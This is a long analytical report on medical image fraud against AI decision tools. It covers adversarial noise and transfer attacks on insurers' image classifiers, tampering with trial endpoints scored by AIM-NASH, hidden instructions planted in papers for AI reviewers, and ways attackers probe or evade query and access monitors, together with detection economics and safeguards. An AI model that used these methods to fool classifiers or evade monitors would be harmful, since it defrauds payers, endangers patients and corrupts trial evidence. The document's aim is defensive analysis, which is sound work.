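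An author caught hiding an instruction in a paper may lose a publication and some standing, but a provider who hides one in a request for payment risks prosecution for fraud and would struggle to defend the white text as a clinical judgement. In the 1998 survey of doctors, worry about prosecution had no detectable effect on whether they bent the rules, but those doctors were exaggerating symptoms and changing diagnoses, which they could defend as honest opinions.

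Hidden text also remains in the file. Reporters found the instructions in papers that anyone could download, and a payer could search every attachment it has ever received. Suppose a practice hides instructions in 100 requests worth $150 each, and being caught would cost it $150,000. If all the requests succeed only because of the instructions, the practice gains $15,000, so a 10% chance that the payer ever runs such a search would cancel the expected profit. But people left the same kind of trace in 17 public papers, so some providers might also assume that nobody would look.

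## Altering images to enter a trial or make a drug look effective

A clinical trial may admit only patients whose scans or tissue images show a certain severity of disease, and it may measure a drug's effect by comparing later images with the first ones. The people who could gain from altering these images differ from those in billing fraud. The sponsor, usually a drug company, pays for the trial and wants the drug to succeed. Hospitals and clinics, known as sites, recruit the patients and usually earn a fee for each one. Patients may want a drug they cannot get any other way.

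A site or patient could alter an image so that someone who does not meet an entry criterion appears to meet it. A sponsor could also alter images taken after treatment to improve the endpoint, the measurement used to judge whether the treatment works.

In their 2018 preprint, Finlayson and colleagues describe tumour burden, the amount of cancer visible on a scan, as a common secondary endpoint in cancer trials. They imagine the FDA requiring a deep learning system to measure it, to make trials faster and more uniform. A company could then perturb its scans and "effectively guarantee" a positive result, even if it later released the images for public inspection. The preprint cites an estimate that median revenue from a cancer drug could reach $1.67 billion within four years of approval.

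In *Science*, Finlayson and colleagues described a trial with matched before-and-after images, in which the company adds noise only to the images taken after treatment. They thought some researchers would do this for money and others to "adjust" a borderline result for a product that might save lives. The second motive resembles that of the doctor who works around an insurer's software, but a false trial result affects every future patient who takes the drug.

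"Guarantee" is too strong for most trials, which compare patients on the drug with patients on a placebo or another treatment. If the company altered every later image, both groups would appear to improve and the drug would look no better than the placebo. Releasing the images would also be riskier than the preprint suggests, because outsiders could measure them with a different model that the same perturbation might not fool.

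### Does AIM-NASH decide or assist?

The endpoint scenario depends on regulators accepting measurements made by an algorithm. They have now accepted one such algorithm, provided a pathologist reviews its output.

AIM-NASH, made by the company PathAI, scores biopsies from patients with MASH (formerly called NASH), a disease in which fat builds up in the liver and causes inflammation and scarring. PathAI (2025) now calls the tool AIM-MASH AI Assist. The tool grades fat and inflammation from 0 to 3, ballooning (swelling of damaged cells) from 0 to 2, and fibrosis (scarring) from 0 to 4. Many trials admit only patients who score at least 4 in total for fat, inflammation and ballooning, with at least 1 point for each, and whose fibrosis has reached a certain stage.

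The European Medicines Agency (EMA) accepted the tool first. Its *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) allows a single central pathologist to use the tool as an aid in phase 2 and phase 3 trials, both to select patients and to measure outcomes. FDA (2025) followed in December, calling AIM-NASH the first AI drug development tool it had qualified. The FDA holds pathologists fully responsible for the final interpretation. According to PathAI's *A New Path Forward*, the FDA's decision covers primary and secondary endpoints for accelerated approval, which lets a drug reach patients on early evidence of benefit.

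The software officially assists the pathologist, but the procedure for disagreements gives it more influence than this role suggests. If the pathologist's view is within one point of the software's score on each feature, the pathologist accepts the software's scores. A second pathologist reviews the slide only if there is a difference of two points or more. If the two pathologists cannot agree, the first one's score is final.

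Someone committing fraud may need to change a score by only one point. That could move a patient from fibrosis stage 1 to stage 2 and into a trial that requires stage 2. Trials in this disease also commonly count a one-stage fall in fibrosis as an improvement. A pathologist who looked at the slide and privately disagreed by one stage would still sign off on the software's answer.

EMA accepted the two-point rule because it reduces individual bias. Pathologists often disagree. In one of PathAI's validation studies, pairs of pathologists gave the same fibrosis stage 61.5% of the time and the same inflammation grade 45.3% of the time. EMA was also concerned that software would largely determine most scores while people scored only the rejected slides. It advised sponsors to test whether using software or human scores for those slides changes the drug's apparent effect.

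In a PathAI study of 1,501 biopsies, the tool raised pathologists' agreement with an expert panel from 0.30 to 0.42 for inflammation and from 0.41 to 0.56 for ballooning, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement barely changed for fat or fibrosis. In its public announcement, EMA compared one pathologist checking the software with the usual consensus of three. The new arrangement saves expert time, but fewer people look at each slide.

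EMA's decision applies only to a locked version of the model, and major changes may require a new decision. Locking keeps scores comparable between trials. It would also help an attacker, because a perturbation that worked once would keep working until PathAI replaced the model.

### Other tools and the regulators' guidance

No other image-reading tool discussed here has reached the same status. Histoindex's *Biomarker Qualification Letter of Intent (LOI)* proposes a machine-learning measure of liver fibrosis, but a letter of intent only begins the FDA's process. In August 2025, the FDA accepted such a letter for measuring liver stiffness by elastography, which sends a vibration through the liver (FDA, 2025). That method needs no biopsy image, so it could eventually reduce the opportunities for tampering.

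Sponsors can use software in a trial before any regulator qualifies it. Imaging Technology News' *Brainomix, Endeavor BioMedicines Present Positive AI Imaging Results in IPF Clinical Trial* (2026) describes software that measured lung CT scans in a phase 2a trial of a drug for lung scarring. The companies presented the results at a medical conference, which does not mean a regulator has accepted them as proof that the drug works.

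PathAI once sought a broader use for its model. The title of its *Biomarker Qualification Letter of Intent (LOI)* proposes the model's scores as a "surrogate endpoint", a measurement that stands in for what patients care about, such as survival. The regulators instead approved the model to help a pathologist produce scores that trials already used.

The FDA's general advice, the draft *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), asks sponsors to judge a model's risk by how much its output counts relative to other evidence (its "influence") and by the consequence of a wrong decision. In the FDA's example of a high-risk model, software alone decides which trial participants can go home after taking a drug with a life-threatening side effect. In its medium-risk example, software checks how full medicine vials are, but staff also measure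 a sample from each batch.

By this reasoning, software that alone measured a trial's main endpoint would be high-risk. A pathologist's review reduces the model's influence, but the two-point rule limits that reduction. The draft tells sponsors to consider cybersecurity risk but leaves it out of scope, so a sponsor could follow the framework and still test its model only on unaltered images.

FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* reports that the agency's drug centre handled more than 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023. That total covers work from the laboratory to manufacturing, so it does not show how many trials relied on software to read images. The FDA and EMA published ten joint principles for AI in drug development in January 2026. Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that turnover among senior officials had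 made the pace of the FDA's AI strategy uncertain.

### From the biopsy to the inspector

Central reading means that experts away from the site, who have no stake in recruiting the patient, score the images from every site. With AIM-NASH, a biopsy passes through these steps:

1. **Preparing the slide.** The site takes a sample of liver, and a laboratory slices and stains it. Someone at the site could send another patient's tissue, or a technician could mislabel a slide. There are no pixels to alter yet.
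2. **Scanning.** A technician scans the glass slides on an approved model of scanner. The technician, or anyone else who can open the laboratory's files, could alter the image.
3. **Upload.** Someone selects the images and the patient's details by hand, or sends a batch of files directly to cloud storage. This is the last good opportunity for the laboratory to change a file, and a second opportunity to attach an image to the wrong patient.
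4. **Central reading.** The software scores the images and the pathologist reviews them. Sponsors, site managers, pathologists, technicians and others have accounts on PathAI's platform, each limited to certain actions. Altering a stored file would probably require someone to exceed those limits, or help from an employee who runs the platform.
5. **Monitoring and audit.** The sponsor's staff or contractors compare what a site reported with its original records. They are better placed to catch a dishonest site than a dishonest sponsor, which employs them.
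6. **Inspection.** A regulator can examine the records of sites, laboratories and the sponsor. The sponsor could falsify data after central reading, but an inspector could compare its database with the scores on the platform.

Because the glass slide survives, an auditor or inspector can scan it again and compare the scores. This is a better check than an insurer usually has for a photograph of a mole. Running the software again on the stored file would not reveal an altered image, since AIM-NASH gave identical scores when PathAI ran it five times on the same images.

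A single changed score would be weak evidence of tampering. When PathAI had the same slides scanned repeatedly, the fibrosis scores agreed 92.6% of the time at one site and 86.8% of the time across three sites. An inspector who rescanned the slides behind 50 unaltered images should therefore expect about four to seven scores to change. But changes caused by rescanning alone should go in both directions. If ten scores changed and up and down were equally likely, the chance that all ten original scores favoured the drug more than the new ones would be about one in 1,000.

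The same variation creates a grey area, like the dermatologist's choice of camera angle. A pathologist may ask for a new scan or stain if the quality is poor. Someone who asked only when the score was inconvenient would be selecting among genuine images.

AIM-NASH can also display coloured overlays that mark where it found each feature. If a perturbation made the software detect fibrosis in healthy tissue, the pathologist might notice colour in the wrong place. This check works less well for ballooning. When at least one of three experts saw ballooning in a small area of tissue, all three saw it only 55.1% of the time, so a misplaced overlay might look like an ordinary difference of opinion. Pathologists can also turn the overlays off.

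CT scans leave no glass slide, but the hospital normally keeps the original file. If a sponsor altered its own copy, comparing the two could reveal the change.

### Why blinding matters

In a blinded trial, patients, doctors and the people who read the images do not know who received the drug. Blinding is usually meant to prevent wishful thinking, but it also hinders deliberate fraud, because a cheat does not know whose images to alter.

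Suppose the drug helps 40% of patients and the placebo 20%. Someone who cannot tell the groups apart alters follow-up images at random, turning a share $a$ of the failures in each group into successes. A success rate of $p$ becomes $p+a(1-p)$, so the difference between the groups becomes

$$(1-a)(p_{\text{drug}}-p_{\text{placebo}})$$

If $a$ is 20%, the success rates rise to 52% and 36%, and the difference shrinks from 20 percentage points to 16, so a cheat who doesn't know which patients got the drug makes a good drug look worse.

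Someone with the list of which patients received the drug and which received placebo can easily make a useless drug look effective. If each group had 100 patients and 20 successes, the cheat would need to alter only 15 of the 200 follow-up images. Making 15 failures in the drug group look like successes would change the result to 35 versus 20, a statistically significant difference on a standard test.

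A cheat could also guess who is taking the drug, since some drugs have revealing side effects. If the guesses were correct 70% of the time, altering 40 failures would on average add 28 successes to the drug group and 12 to the placebo group. The result would be 48 successes to 32, which is also significant, but there would be many more alterations for someone to discover.

Even when readers are blinded, other people may be able to tell which images to alter. A dishonest sponsor might obtain the treatment list from the people who hold it, and the site knows when each biopsy took place even if the pathologist does not. In a single-arm trial, which has no comparison group, every patient receives the drug, so anyone who can identify the later images knows which ones to improve. The matched images in the *Science* scenario are therefore most dangerous in this kind of trial.

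### Patients who do not belong in the trial

A trial site can alter an entry image without knowing who will receive the drug. It only needs to know the entry threshold, which it must already know to recruit patients.

This fraud may harm the sponsor. Suppose 20% of the patients in the earlier trial were never ill enough to qualify, and a site altered their first images to get them in. Their unaltered follow-up images would show mild disease, so all of them would seem to have improved, whether they took the drug or the placebo. The success rates would again be 52% and 36%. To detect that smaller difference as reliably, the sponsor would need nearly 90% more patients. The ineligible patients would bear the risks of an experimental drug for a disease too mild to justify it.

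This gives sponsors a strong reason to check entry scores, though a sponsor short of participants might be less careful. Central reading is one response, because the site that earns the fee no longer assigns the score.

Regulators have disqualified trial investigators for submitting false data. The billing cases described earlier, such as the surgeon's rounded-up tumour measurement and the apparently copied scans in Wuxi, did not involve trials, so they are weak evidence of how often trial sites inflate entry scores. They do suggest that a dishonest site would think of reporting a false number or submitting someone else's scan before it thought of perturbing an image.

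Inflated entry scores are hard to prove because honest error produces a similar pattern. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a trial that requires a score of 4, and nobody cheats. Half of them truly score 3 and half truly score 4, and one reading in five puts a person on the wrong side of the cutoff. The trial admits 500 people, of whom 100 do not qualify. If a second reader with the same error rate scores those 500 again, 160 of them, or 32%, will score below 4.

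A sponsor would therefore learn little from the overall number of patients who failed a second reading. It could learn more by mixing entry slides with follow-up slides, hiding the dates and sites from the readers, and comparing failure rates between sites. If most sites had rates near 32% and one had 60%, that site would deserve a visit. The sponsor could detect altered files this way only if the readers used the glass slides or new scans of them. It would not detect that a site had sent tissue from a sicker patient unless someone also checked whose tissue it was.

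### Entry or endpoint?

Altering images to get a patient into a trial is more plausible than altering them to make a drug look effective. A trial may have many sites, each site can gain from enrolling a single patient, and one person may be able to carry out the fraud. A sponsor that wanted to alter endpoints would have to get past the blinding, gain access to files held by other organisations, and probably involve several people, any of whom could report it. It would also risk losing the drug and being prosecuted.

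The amount at stake partly offsets this. A sponsor might gain a product worth billions, while a site gains a fee, so a sponsor could find even a risky fraud worthwhile. But a sponsor also has subtler ways to improve its results, because AI-based measurement can change a trial's outcome. *Artificial Intelligence-Powered Quality Assurance*, a 2025 review, reports that AIM-MASH found significant treatment effects that pathologists reading by hand had missed. These may be real effects that noisy readings had hidden. Even so, a sponsor that could choose its method after seeing both sets of results would have little need to alter images, so a trial should name its method in advance.

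Someone trying to get an ineligible patient into a trial is also unlikely to add invisible noise to the slide image. Sending tissue from a patient who clearly qualifies is easier, and the deception would still work if the slide were rescanned.

A sponsor can get what it needs to design a perturbation more easily than a site can. It may have thousands of old images and a legitimate reason to run the model on them, which would let it study how the scores respond to small changes. Continuous scores would also help, because a pathologist can contest a whole stage but could hardly tell whether fibrosis should score 2.3 or 2.6. *AI-based automation of enrollment criteria and endpoint assessment in clinical trials* used continuous scores in place of whole stages to reanalyse the earlier ATLAS trial, and found a greater change in fibrosis among treated responders than with placebo. If a regulator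 accepted such a score from software alone in a single-arm trial, a sponsor could shift the average with changes too small for any reader to dispute.

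## What would make altered images a practical threat

A dental or dermatology practice that wanted to deceive an insurer's software would have less access to the model than a drug company may have in a trial. The practice already controls the image file, but it would also need a stand-in model resembling the insurer's and some way to learn whether an alteration had worked. How hard these are to get depends largely on the insurer.

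### Guessing the payer's model

In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2021), Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues measured how much less effective an attack becomes when the attacker guesses wrong about the target model. They trained pairs of classifiers on eye photographs, chest X-rays and lymph node tissue, used one model in each pair to compute small changes to the images, and tested the altered images on the other. They scored each target by how reliably it ranked diseased images above healthy ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

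When the eye classifier and the attacker's stand-in model were both pretrained on ImageNet, the attack reduced the classifier's score from 0.94 to 0.00 if the two models shared a design, and to 0.24 if they did not. Models trained from scratch were harder to attack. The eye classifier then scored 0.86 on unaltered images, and 0.80 under attack when the stand-in had a different design and had been trained on a smaller, separate set of images. For the tissue classifiers, by contrast, pretraining on ImageNet did not improve accuracy, and it made attacks transfer less well from the stand-in to the target.

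Bortsova and colleagues advised developers to ask whether users have a motive to manipulate the output and whether they could alter the input undetected. If so, developers should keep the design and training data private and avoid standard components. An insurer that judges dental X-rays would have to answer yes to both questions. But training the eye classifier from scratch lowered its score on unaltered images from 0.94 to 0.86, so an insurer that followed this advice might make more errors on genuine claims every day to guard against fraud that may never happen. Training on its own private images would probably reduce accuracy less.

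Later work gives less reason to rely on secrecy. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) tested how well attacks transferred among 60 programs that detect faked images. As in the medical experiments, attacks transferred better between programs that shared a base network or training data. But an attack built on one stand-in could fail where an attack built on another would succeed, so the paper concludes that hiding a model's details does not show that the model is robust. An attacker with many stand-ins would still have to find out which one worked, so secrecy protects an insurer best when attackers get little feedback.

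*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks on medical images that were developed on a stand-in model, without access to the target. They succeeded 52.8% to 95.4% of the time against convolutional networks, the family that includes ResNet-50, and 84.5% to 100% of the time against transformers, a newer family. These figures probably overstate the danger to an insurer. The models had not been trained on the medical tasks, so they may have misclassified many of the images even without an attack. Any wrong answer counted as a success, but a provider trying to defraud an insurer needs a specific one. The stand-in also always came from the same family as the target, and some of the changes to the images were clearly visible.

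### Why probing is conspicuous

An attacker who cannot guess the model can send it inputs and study the outputs. Eykholt and colleagues argue that researchers usually assume attackers can do this, and they examine one medical example in detail.

One published attack targets software that monitors who opens patients' records in a hospital. The software treats a week of accesses as a network linking staff to patients and flags links that look out of place. In the attack, a doctor or nurse who wants to read a record without a good reason also opens a calculated selection of other records, so that the improper access looks normal and the covering accesses raise no alarm themselves.

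The attack assumes that the doctor or nurse knows the model's internals. Its designers argue that people can infer them from the model's answers. Eykholt and colleagues ask how a nurse would get any answers, since the hospital's IT staff would run the monitor, and how the nurse would hide so many test queries.

The attack also requires knowledge of other people's accesses. When the attacker knew the complete log, the improper access escaped detection 77% of the time and the covering accesses 100% of the time. When the attacker knew only 30% of the log, those rates fell to 70% and 25%. Even 30% is a lot to assume. An average week contained 82,498 accesses, so the attacker would need to know of about 24,700. A doctor who saw 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would know of about 140.

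That estimate is probably too low, because it counts one access per patient and ignores most of what colleagues do. Even if the true figure were ten times the estimate, the doctor would know of less than 6% of the accesses needed. Someone in IT could supply the rest, but that person could bypass the monitor.

A dermatologist altering a photograph is in a better position, because everything that has to change is in the practice's own file. The objection about access to the model still applies, since the insurer runs the classifier on its own computers.

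Eykholt and colleagues also reviewed four documented attacks on commercial systems, most of them by security researchers. In three, the system answered as many queries as the attacker sent. In the fourth, the facial recognition company Clearview AI had left source code and credentials on a badly configured server. One of the first three targets, the email security company Proofpoint, attached its model's scores to the messages it scanned, which let researchers collect the scores and train a copy of the model. An insurer that printed its classifier's confidence score on every refusal letter would expose the classifier to the same kind of copying.

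Eykholt and colleagues measured how conspicuous probing is by attacking classifiers of everyday objects without using their internals. All 100 attacks on each model succeeded, after an average of 63 queries on an ordinary model and 72 on one trained to resist attack. The researchers then added alarms that compared each new query with the previous 50. Depending on the alarm and the model, the alarms detected 66 to 92 of 100 attacks, after an average of 17 to 34 queries. Probing is easy to spot because each image is almost the same as the one before it.

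An attacker can hide these near-copies among ordinary images. Placing 35 rounds of ordinary queries between suspicious ones raised the attacker's success rate against one alarm only from 13% to 23%. Longer gaps evaded the alarm almost every time but required many more queries.

The alarm produced no false matches among 117,577 different landmark photographs. Chest or dental X-rays resemble each other much more, and the study did not test them. An insurer would also receive legitimate near-copies whenever a dentist took the same view twice. It could probably distinguish these from an attack, because two real exposures differ slightly in position, whereas images from two steps of an attack line up exactly and differ only by a faint pattern.

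Such alarms cannot stop someone who never sends a suspicious image. Eykholt and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could submit ordinary images, record the answers, train a copy of the model and attack the copy in private. A chain of dental clinics that files thousands of claims a year collects such answers through routine billing. However, a copy trained on payments and refusals would also learn the effects of missing forms and mismatched codes, so it would be a poor guide to how the insurer's software responds to X-rays.

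### What a claim decision reveals

A provider does not normally learn from a claim decision how close an image came to approval. If the classifier approves at a score of 50%, an attacker who raised an image's score from 20% to 45% would still see only a refusal. With access to the score, the attacker would know to keep changing the image in the same direction.

Refusals also harm the attacker in a way that laboratory experiments usually ignore. Eykholt and colleagues point out that in security systems, a query that triggers an alarm harms the attacker much more than one that passes. Researchers have designed attacks to minimize such queries, but these attacks still triggered a few hundred alarms. For a provider, each refused request is such an alarm, and many payers' rules require a clinician to look at it.

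Medicare's WISeR trial allows unlimited resubmissions. But under CMS's *wiser payment methodology*, the technology companies bear the cost of each one, so they have a reason to notice a provider who keeps sending nearly identical images.

### When would it pay?

An earlier comparison of a single gain with a single penalty left out the cost of preparing an attack and the claims that a payer would have approved anyway. Including both, a practice's expected net gain is

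$$G = n\big[(p_1-p_0)\,g - dL\big] - F$$

- $n$ is the number of claims with altered images.
- $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the chances of approval before and after the alteration.
- $g$ is the payment for an approved claim.
- $d$ is the chance that the payer detects and penalises an altered claim, and $L$ is the penalty.
- $F$ is the cost of setting up the attack.

Suppose, for illustration, that a practice alters images on 200 claims worth $1,000 each, raising the chance of approval from 60% to 90%. The practice gains 60 extra approvals worth $60,000, or $40,000 after the $20,000 cost of setting up the attack. At $30,000 per claim, penalties on all 200 claims would come to $6 million, so the scheme is profitable on average only if $d$, the chance that a claim is caught and penalized, is below about 0.67%, or one in 150.

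How strict that limit is depends on what happens after the first discovery. If the payer detected each altered image independently and penalized the practice only for that claim, the practice could break even despite a 74% chance of getting caught at least once. But an investigator who finds one altered image will probably check the others. If one discovery exposed all 200, the chance of any discovery would have to stay below 0.67%, which means the chance of detection for each claim would have to be below about one in 30,000.

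The calculation also overstates the attacker's gain by treating the whole payment as profit. If the practice performs the treatment and spends half of the $1,000 on staff and materials, the highest tolerable value of $d$ falls to 0.17%. A scheme with fewer than 67 claims would not recover its set-up cost even if the practice were never caught.

If a person reads the image and makes the decision, and the alteration doesn't affect their reading, $p_1$ returns to $p_0$. The practice then gains nothing and still bears the set-up cost and the risk. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* suggests that alterations that mislead software often don't change a clinician's interpretation. The interpretation stayed the same for 95.9% of altered images in a test with one disease and for 73.8% in a test with many diseases. Human review may therefore remove most of the gain.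 However, the attack used full knowledge of the classifier, and a changed interpretation would not necessarily favour the provider.

### Is $30,000 a realistic penalty?

For claims on government money, $30,000 is near the top of the realistic range. The False Claims Act (U.S. Code, *False claims*) imposes a civil penalty for each violation plus three times the government's loss. The Department of Justice's *Civil Monetary Penalties Inflation Adjustments for 2025* (2025) sets the penalty at $14,308 to $28,619. These amounts still apply because a government shutdown prevented publication of the inflation data needed to raise them (Vought, 2026, *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*).

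If the government lost the full $1,000 on a claim, the total would be between $17,308 and $31,619. The practice in the example would then need $d$ to be below 1.16% at the lower total, or below 0.63% at the higher one. The formula applies this total even to claims the payer would have approved anyway, though a court might find a smaller loss or none on those claims.

The law does not require proof that the provider specifically intended to defraud the government, and reckless disregard of the truth counts as knowledge. A dentist who bought a program that "enhanced" X-rays and raised approval rates would risk liability by not asking how it worked. The law also covers anyone who causes someone else to present a false claim, which could include the program's seller.

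A doctor who altered an image to get payment for care the patient needed might have a better defence, because the doctor could argue that the claim was true even though the record was false. This argument resembles Slee's distinction between an attack and a workaround, but a court might not accept it if the alteration was noise calculated to change the AI's output.

The False Claims Act does not protect a private insurer's own money. A dentist who deceived such an insurer could still face prison, as Charmoli did, or lose a licence or a place in the insurer's network. Those losses could greatly exceed $30,000, but they do not grow in proportion to the number of claims. Gibson Dunn's *False Claims Act 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports more than $1.8 billion in settlements and judgments across all industries in the first half of the year. That total shows active enforcement, but not how likely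 a particular provider is to get caught.

### Noise compared with simpler fraud

The same formula can be used to compare calculated noise with two simpler methods, sending another patient's image and overstating what an image shows. The table below gives the highest chance of detection at which each method is still profitable, assuming that each raises the chance of approval to 90% when it works and that the simpler methods cost nothing to set up.

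| Method | Image software decides | A person reads the image | The payer relies on the written report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated noise | 0.67% | No gain | No gain |
| Another patient's image | 1% | 1% | No gain |
| Overstated reading | No gain | No gain | 1% |

Substituting another patient's image works whether software or a person reads it, so a cheat would normally prefer it to adding noise. Noise is the better choice only if it is harder to detect by enough to justify its set-up cost. In this example, that cost is $100 per claim, so noise is better only if substitution raises the chance of a penalty by more than a third of a percentage point compared with noise.

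### What would have to change

The most important change would be for insurers to approve claims based only on an image model's output, which no insurer is yet known to do. Otherwise, altering an image has little effect on approval.

Strong identity checks would also make altered images a more practical threat, because they would remove the main reason to prefer another patient's image. Finlayson and colleagues predicted in *Science* that such checks would push cheats towards adding noise to images, and the comparison above shows why this could happen even if noise remained expensive.

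If many insurers bought the same model, one good substitute for it would work for attacking all of them. Someone could also prepare the attack once and sell it to many practices. Splitting the $20,000 cost among 100 practices would bring it to $200 each, less than the $300 expected gain from a single altered claim. But any practice that bought the attack could testify against the seller.

Ready-made tools would reduce the set-up cost in the same way. Removing that cost entirely would raise the tolerable chance of detection only from 0.67% to 1% for the practice with 200 claims, but it would turn a certain loss into a possible profit for a practice with 20 claims. Cheap tools would therefore do more to increase the number of possible attackers than to help large ones.

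Instant feedback would help a practice choose which images to alter. In the example, the payer would have approved 120 of the 200 claims anyway, so altering those images added risk but no income. If the practice could identify the other 80 in advance and alter only those, it would gain the same 60 approvals, and the chance of detection it could tolerate would rise to 1.67%. A practice might get this information from a clinic version of the insurer's software, without submitting any claims.

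Finally, the payer would have to audit few approvals. An insurer that automates to save money may be tempted to make several of these changes at once by letting the model issue approvals, answering immediately and spending little on checks afterwards. Other changes could help an attacker in one way but hinder them in another. A shared model would let its vendor see suspicious images from many insurers, and an insurer that pays for strong identity checks may also be more willing to pay for audits.

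India's public health insurance scheme, AB PM-JAY, already flags reused images and has sought image-reading tools, but only to assist human adjudicators. It therefore doesn't yet meet the most important condition for altered images to be a practical threat, which is that AI decides claims without human review.

### Safeguards and their limits

The most direct safeguard against calculated noise is a digital fingerprint, or hash, made when the camera or scanner captures the image. A hash is a short string computed from the file, and changing even one pixel almost certainly changes it. If the device stores the hash where the provider cannot rewrite it, the payer can check whether the submitted file is the original. A digital signature adds proof of which device made the file.

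The main gap, which Finlayson and colleagues described themselves in 2018, is that a patch fixed to the camera lens changes the image before the device captures it, so the hash still matches. The hash also matches if the photograph shows another patient's mole, or a tooth that the dentist has just broken. It can fail to match even when there is no fraud, because compressing or cropping an image changes its hash.

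Introducing such checks across a health system would be difficult. In 2018, five vendors of electronic health records served about half of the American market and hundreds served the rest. There was no universal way to verify that a message was intact. In *Science*, Finlayson and colleagues suggested extending the federal rules that govern how laboratories handle samples. A single insurer could start smaller by requiring its own camera app for one expensive treatment.

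Comparing a new image with a patient's earlier ones can reveal substitution. If the payer checks only that the images show the same patient, the comparison does little against added noise, and relying on it alone could encourage cheats to switch to noise. To help detect noise as well, the payer could run its classifier on both images. If the classifier rates an old photograph of a mole as harmless and a new one as dangerous, but a dermatologist sees no difference between them, the new file deserves a closer look.

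Random audits of approved claims raise $d$. Suppose auditors select 1% of approvals and compare each submitted file with the original on the provider's device. If the comparison always exposed noise, $d$ would be at least 1%, enough to make the example unprofitable. A practice that altered 200 images would have an 87% chance of having at least one selected. The audit needs a trustworthy original, since a dishonest practice could hand over the altered file again, but a hash stored at capture would reveal the substitution.

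An auditor who looked only at the submitted image of a borderline mole could not tell tampering from an ordinary software error or a difference of opinion.

Limits on resubmission would give attackers less feedback, but they would also hurt honest providers who had forgotten a document. A payer could instead let providers resubmit freely but have a person review any request with a slightly changed image. The payer would have to compare images across all its providers, because an attacker could spread the attempts over several accounts.

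Independent imaging would prevent most of this manipulation. If someone with no stake in the claim took the picture and sent it directly to the payer, the provider could not alter the file, put a patch on the lens or choose an angle that favors the claim. Finlayson and colleagues proposed a weaker version in 2018, in which a third party processes the raw images, but the provider would still control the camera. A second appointment for imaging is hard to justify for a $1,000 crown, and a second X-ray exposes the patient to more radiation. The expense would be easier to justify for major surgery.

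| Safeguard | Noise in the file | Another patient's image | Patch on the lens | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash at capture | Catches it | Misses it | Misses it | No known use by a payer |
| Comparison with earlier images | Usually misses it | Catches reused images and some others | May catch it | AB PM-JAY flags reused images; Pearl sells a similar search |
| Random human audit | Catches it if the auditor has the original | May miss it | Catches it if the patch is visible | CMS audits WISeR decisions and samples paid Medicare claims |
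| Limits on resubmission | Slow the attacker's search | Little effect | Little effect | WISeR has no limit |
| Independent imaging | Prevents it | Prevents it if staff check identity | Prevents it | No known use against altered images |

Protecting the model itself is less reliable. In the chest X-ray experiments, the attack reduced one classifier's score from 0.80 to 0.44. Smoothing or compressing the altered images raised the score only to about 0.46. Training the classifier on altered images raised it to 0.54 at best, which is barely better than guessing.

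### Early signs of an attack

The software vendor, rather than the insurer, might see the first signs of fraud. A practice that tested alterations on a clinic version of the product would run many almost identical images through it in a short time. If the software ran on the vendor's servers, the vendor could look for this pattern. It would see nothing if the practice instead tested offline on its own substitute model.

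After an insurer introduces image-based approval, it could track changes in each dentist's approval rate. If a dentist's approval rate for crowns jumped while the patients' dental histories stayed much the same, the dentist might have learned to satisfy the software. Better photography could also raise the rate, so the insurer would need to inspect the original files.

The distribution of scores could also look suspicious. Unaltered images of doubtful moles should receive a wide range of scores, so a practice whose doubtful cases all scored near certainty, as images altered by white-box attack did in the 2018 experiments, would stand out. A more careful attacker might stop altering each image as soon as it passed, but this would leave an unusual cluster of scores just above the threshold.

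An insurer could run a second classifier, with a different design and different training data, on a sample of approved images. Bortsova and colleagues' results suggest that a perturbation made for one model will often work less well on the other. If the two classifiers often disagreed on one provider's images, the insurer would have reason to investigate, but agreement would not prove the images were genuine.

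Audits can also warn an insurer of altered images. Suppose auditors normally disagree with 10% of the software's approvals, but disagree with 12 of 40 from one dentist. The chance of at least that many disagreements from an ordinary dentist is about one in 2,600. An insurer that audited 10,000 dentists this way should expect about four such results by chance, so it should ask for the original images before accusing anyone.

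Another sign might be sellers advertising image "enhancement" for its effect on claim approvals rather than on diagnosis, much as some vendors of AI scribes advertise extra revenue.
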